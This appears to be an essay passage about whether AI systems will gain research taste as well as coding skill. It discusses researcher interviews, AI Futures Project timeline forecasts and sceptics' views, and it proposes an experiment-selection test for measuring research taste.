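People who expect fast progress think AI will acquire research taste soon after coding skill. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected AI to go from helping with programming to working more independently and eventually making discoveries. One company researcher said a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good" at AI research. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The interviews predate the models of 2026, and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part.

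Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project makes a more precise guess. Under his December 2025 settings, AI would match the research taste of a median researcher at an AI company by about May 2030, when it would also make coding about ten times as fast. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April 2026 his median date for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. That revision concerns coding, so a forecaster who thinks taste is a separate skill need not move her date for taste forward by as much.

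Sceptics expect agents to keep improving at well-defined tasks while people continue to choose the problems and decide when to start again. Kirgis and colleagues do not claim that agents will never learn to make these choices. They also acknowledge that AI companies may be able to make rapid progress without open-ended research, by having agents try many small changes and keep those that improve a measurable score. If so, poor research taste would slow progress much less than the AI Futures Project's model implies.

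A direct test would have experts and AI models choose from the same list of proposed experiments before anyone knew the results. A laboratory would then run every experiment, including those nobody chose, and compare how much progress each group's choices produced with the same amount of computing. If it ran only the popular choices, it would not discover the good ideas that everyone had missed.

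The test would need to be much larger than Baig and colleagues'. If experts can pick the better of two experiments 60 per cent of the time and a model is only guessing, each would have to judge about 380 pairs for the test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Repeating the test with each new generation of models would show how fast taste improves as capability grows. That rate matters most to the AI Futures Project's forecast of progress after AI takes over coding. If new models write much better code but are no better at choosing experiments, forecasters should expect slower progress after that point.

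Even this test would cover only choices that experiments can check fairly quickly. Researchers could test whether agents can manage a whole project by repeating Kirgis and colleagues' experiment on many more unpublished papers, with reviewers who did not know which papers AI had written. An agent that kept abandoning good ideas too early would do badly in that experiment, even if it was excellent at choosing between two experiments.
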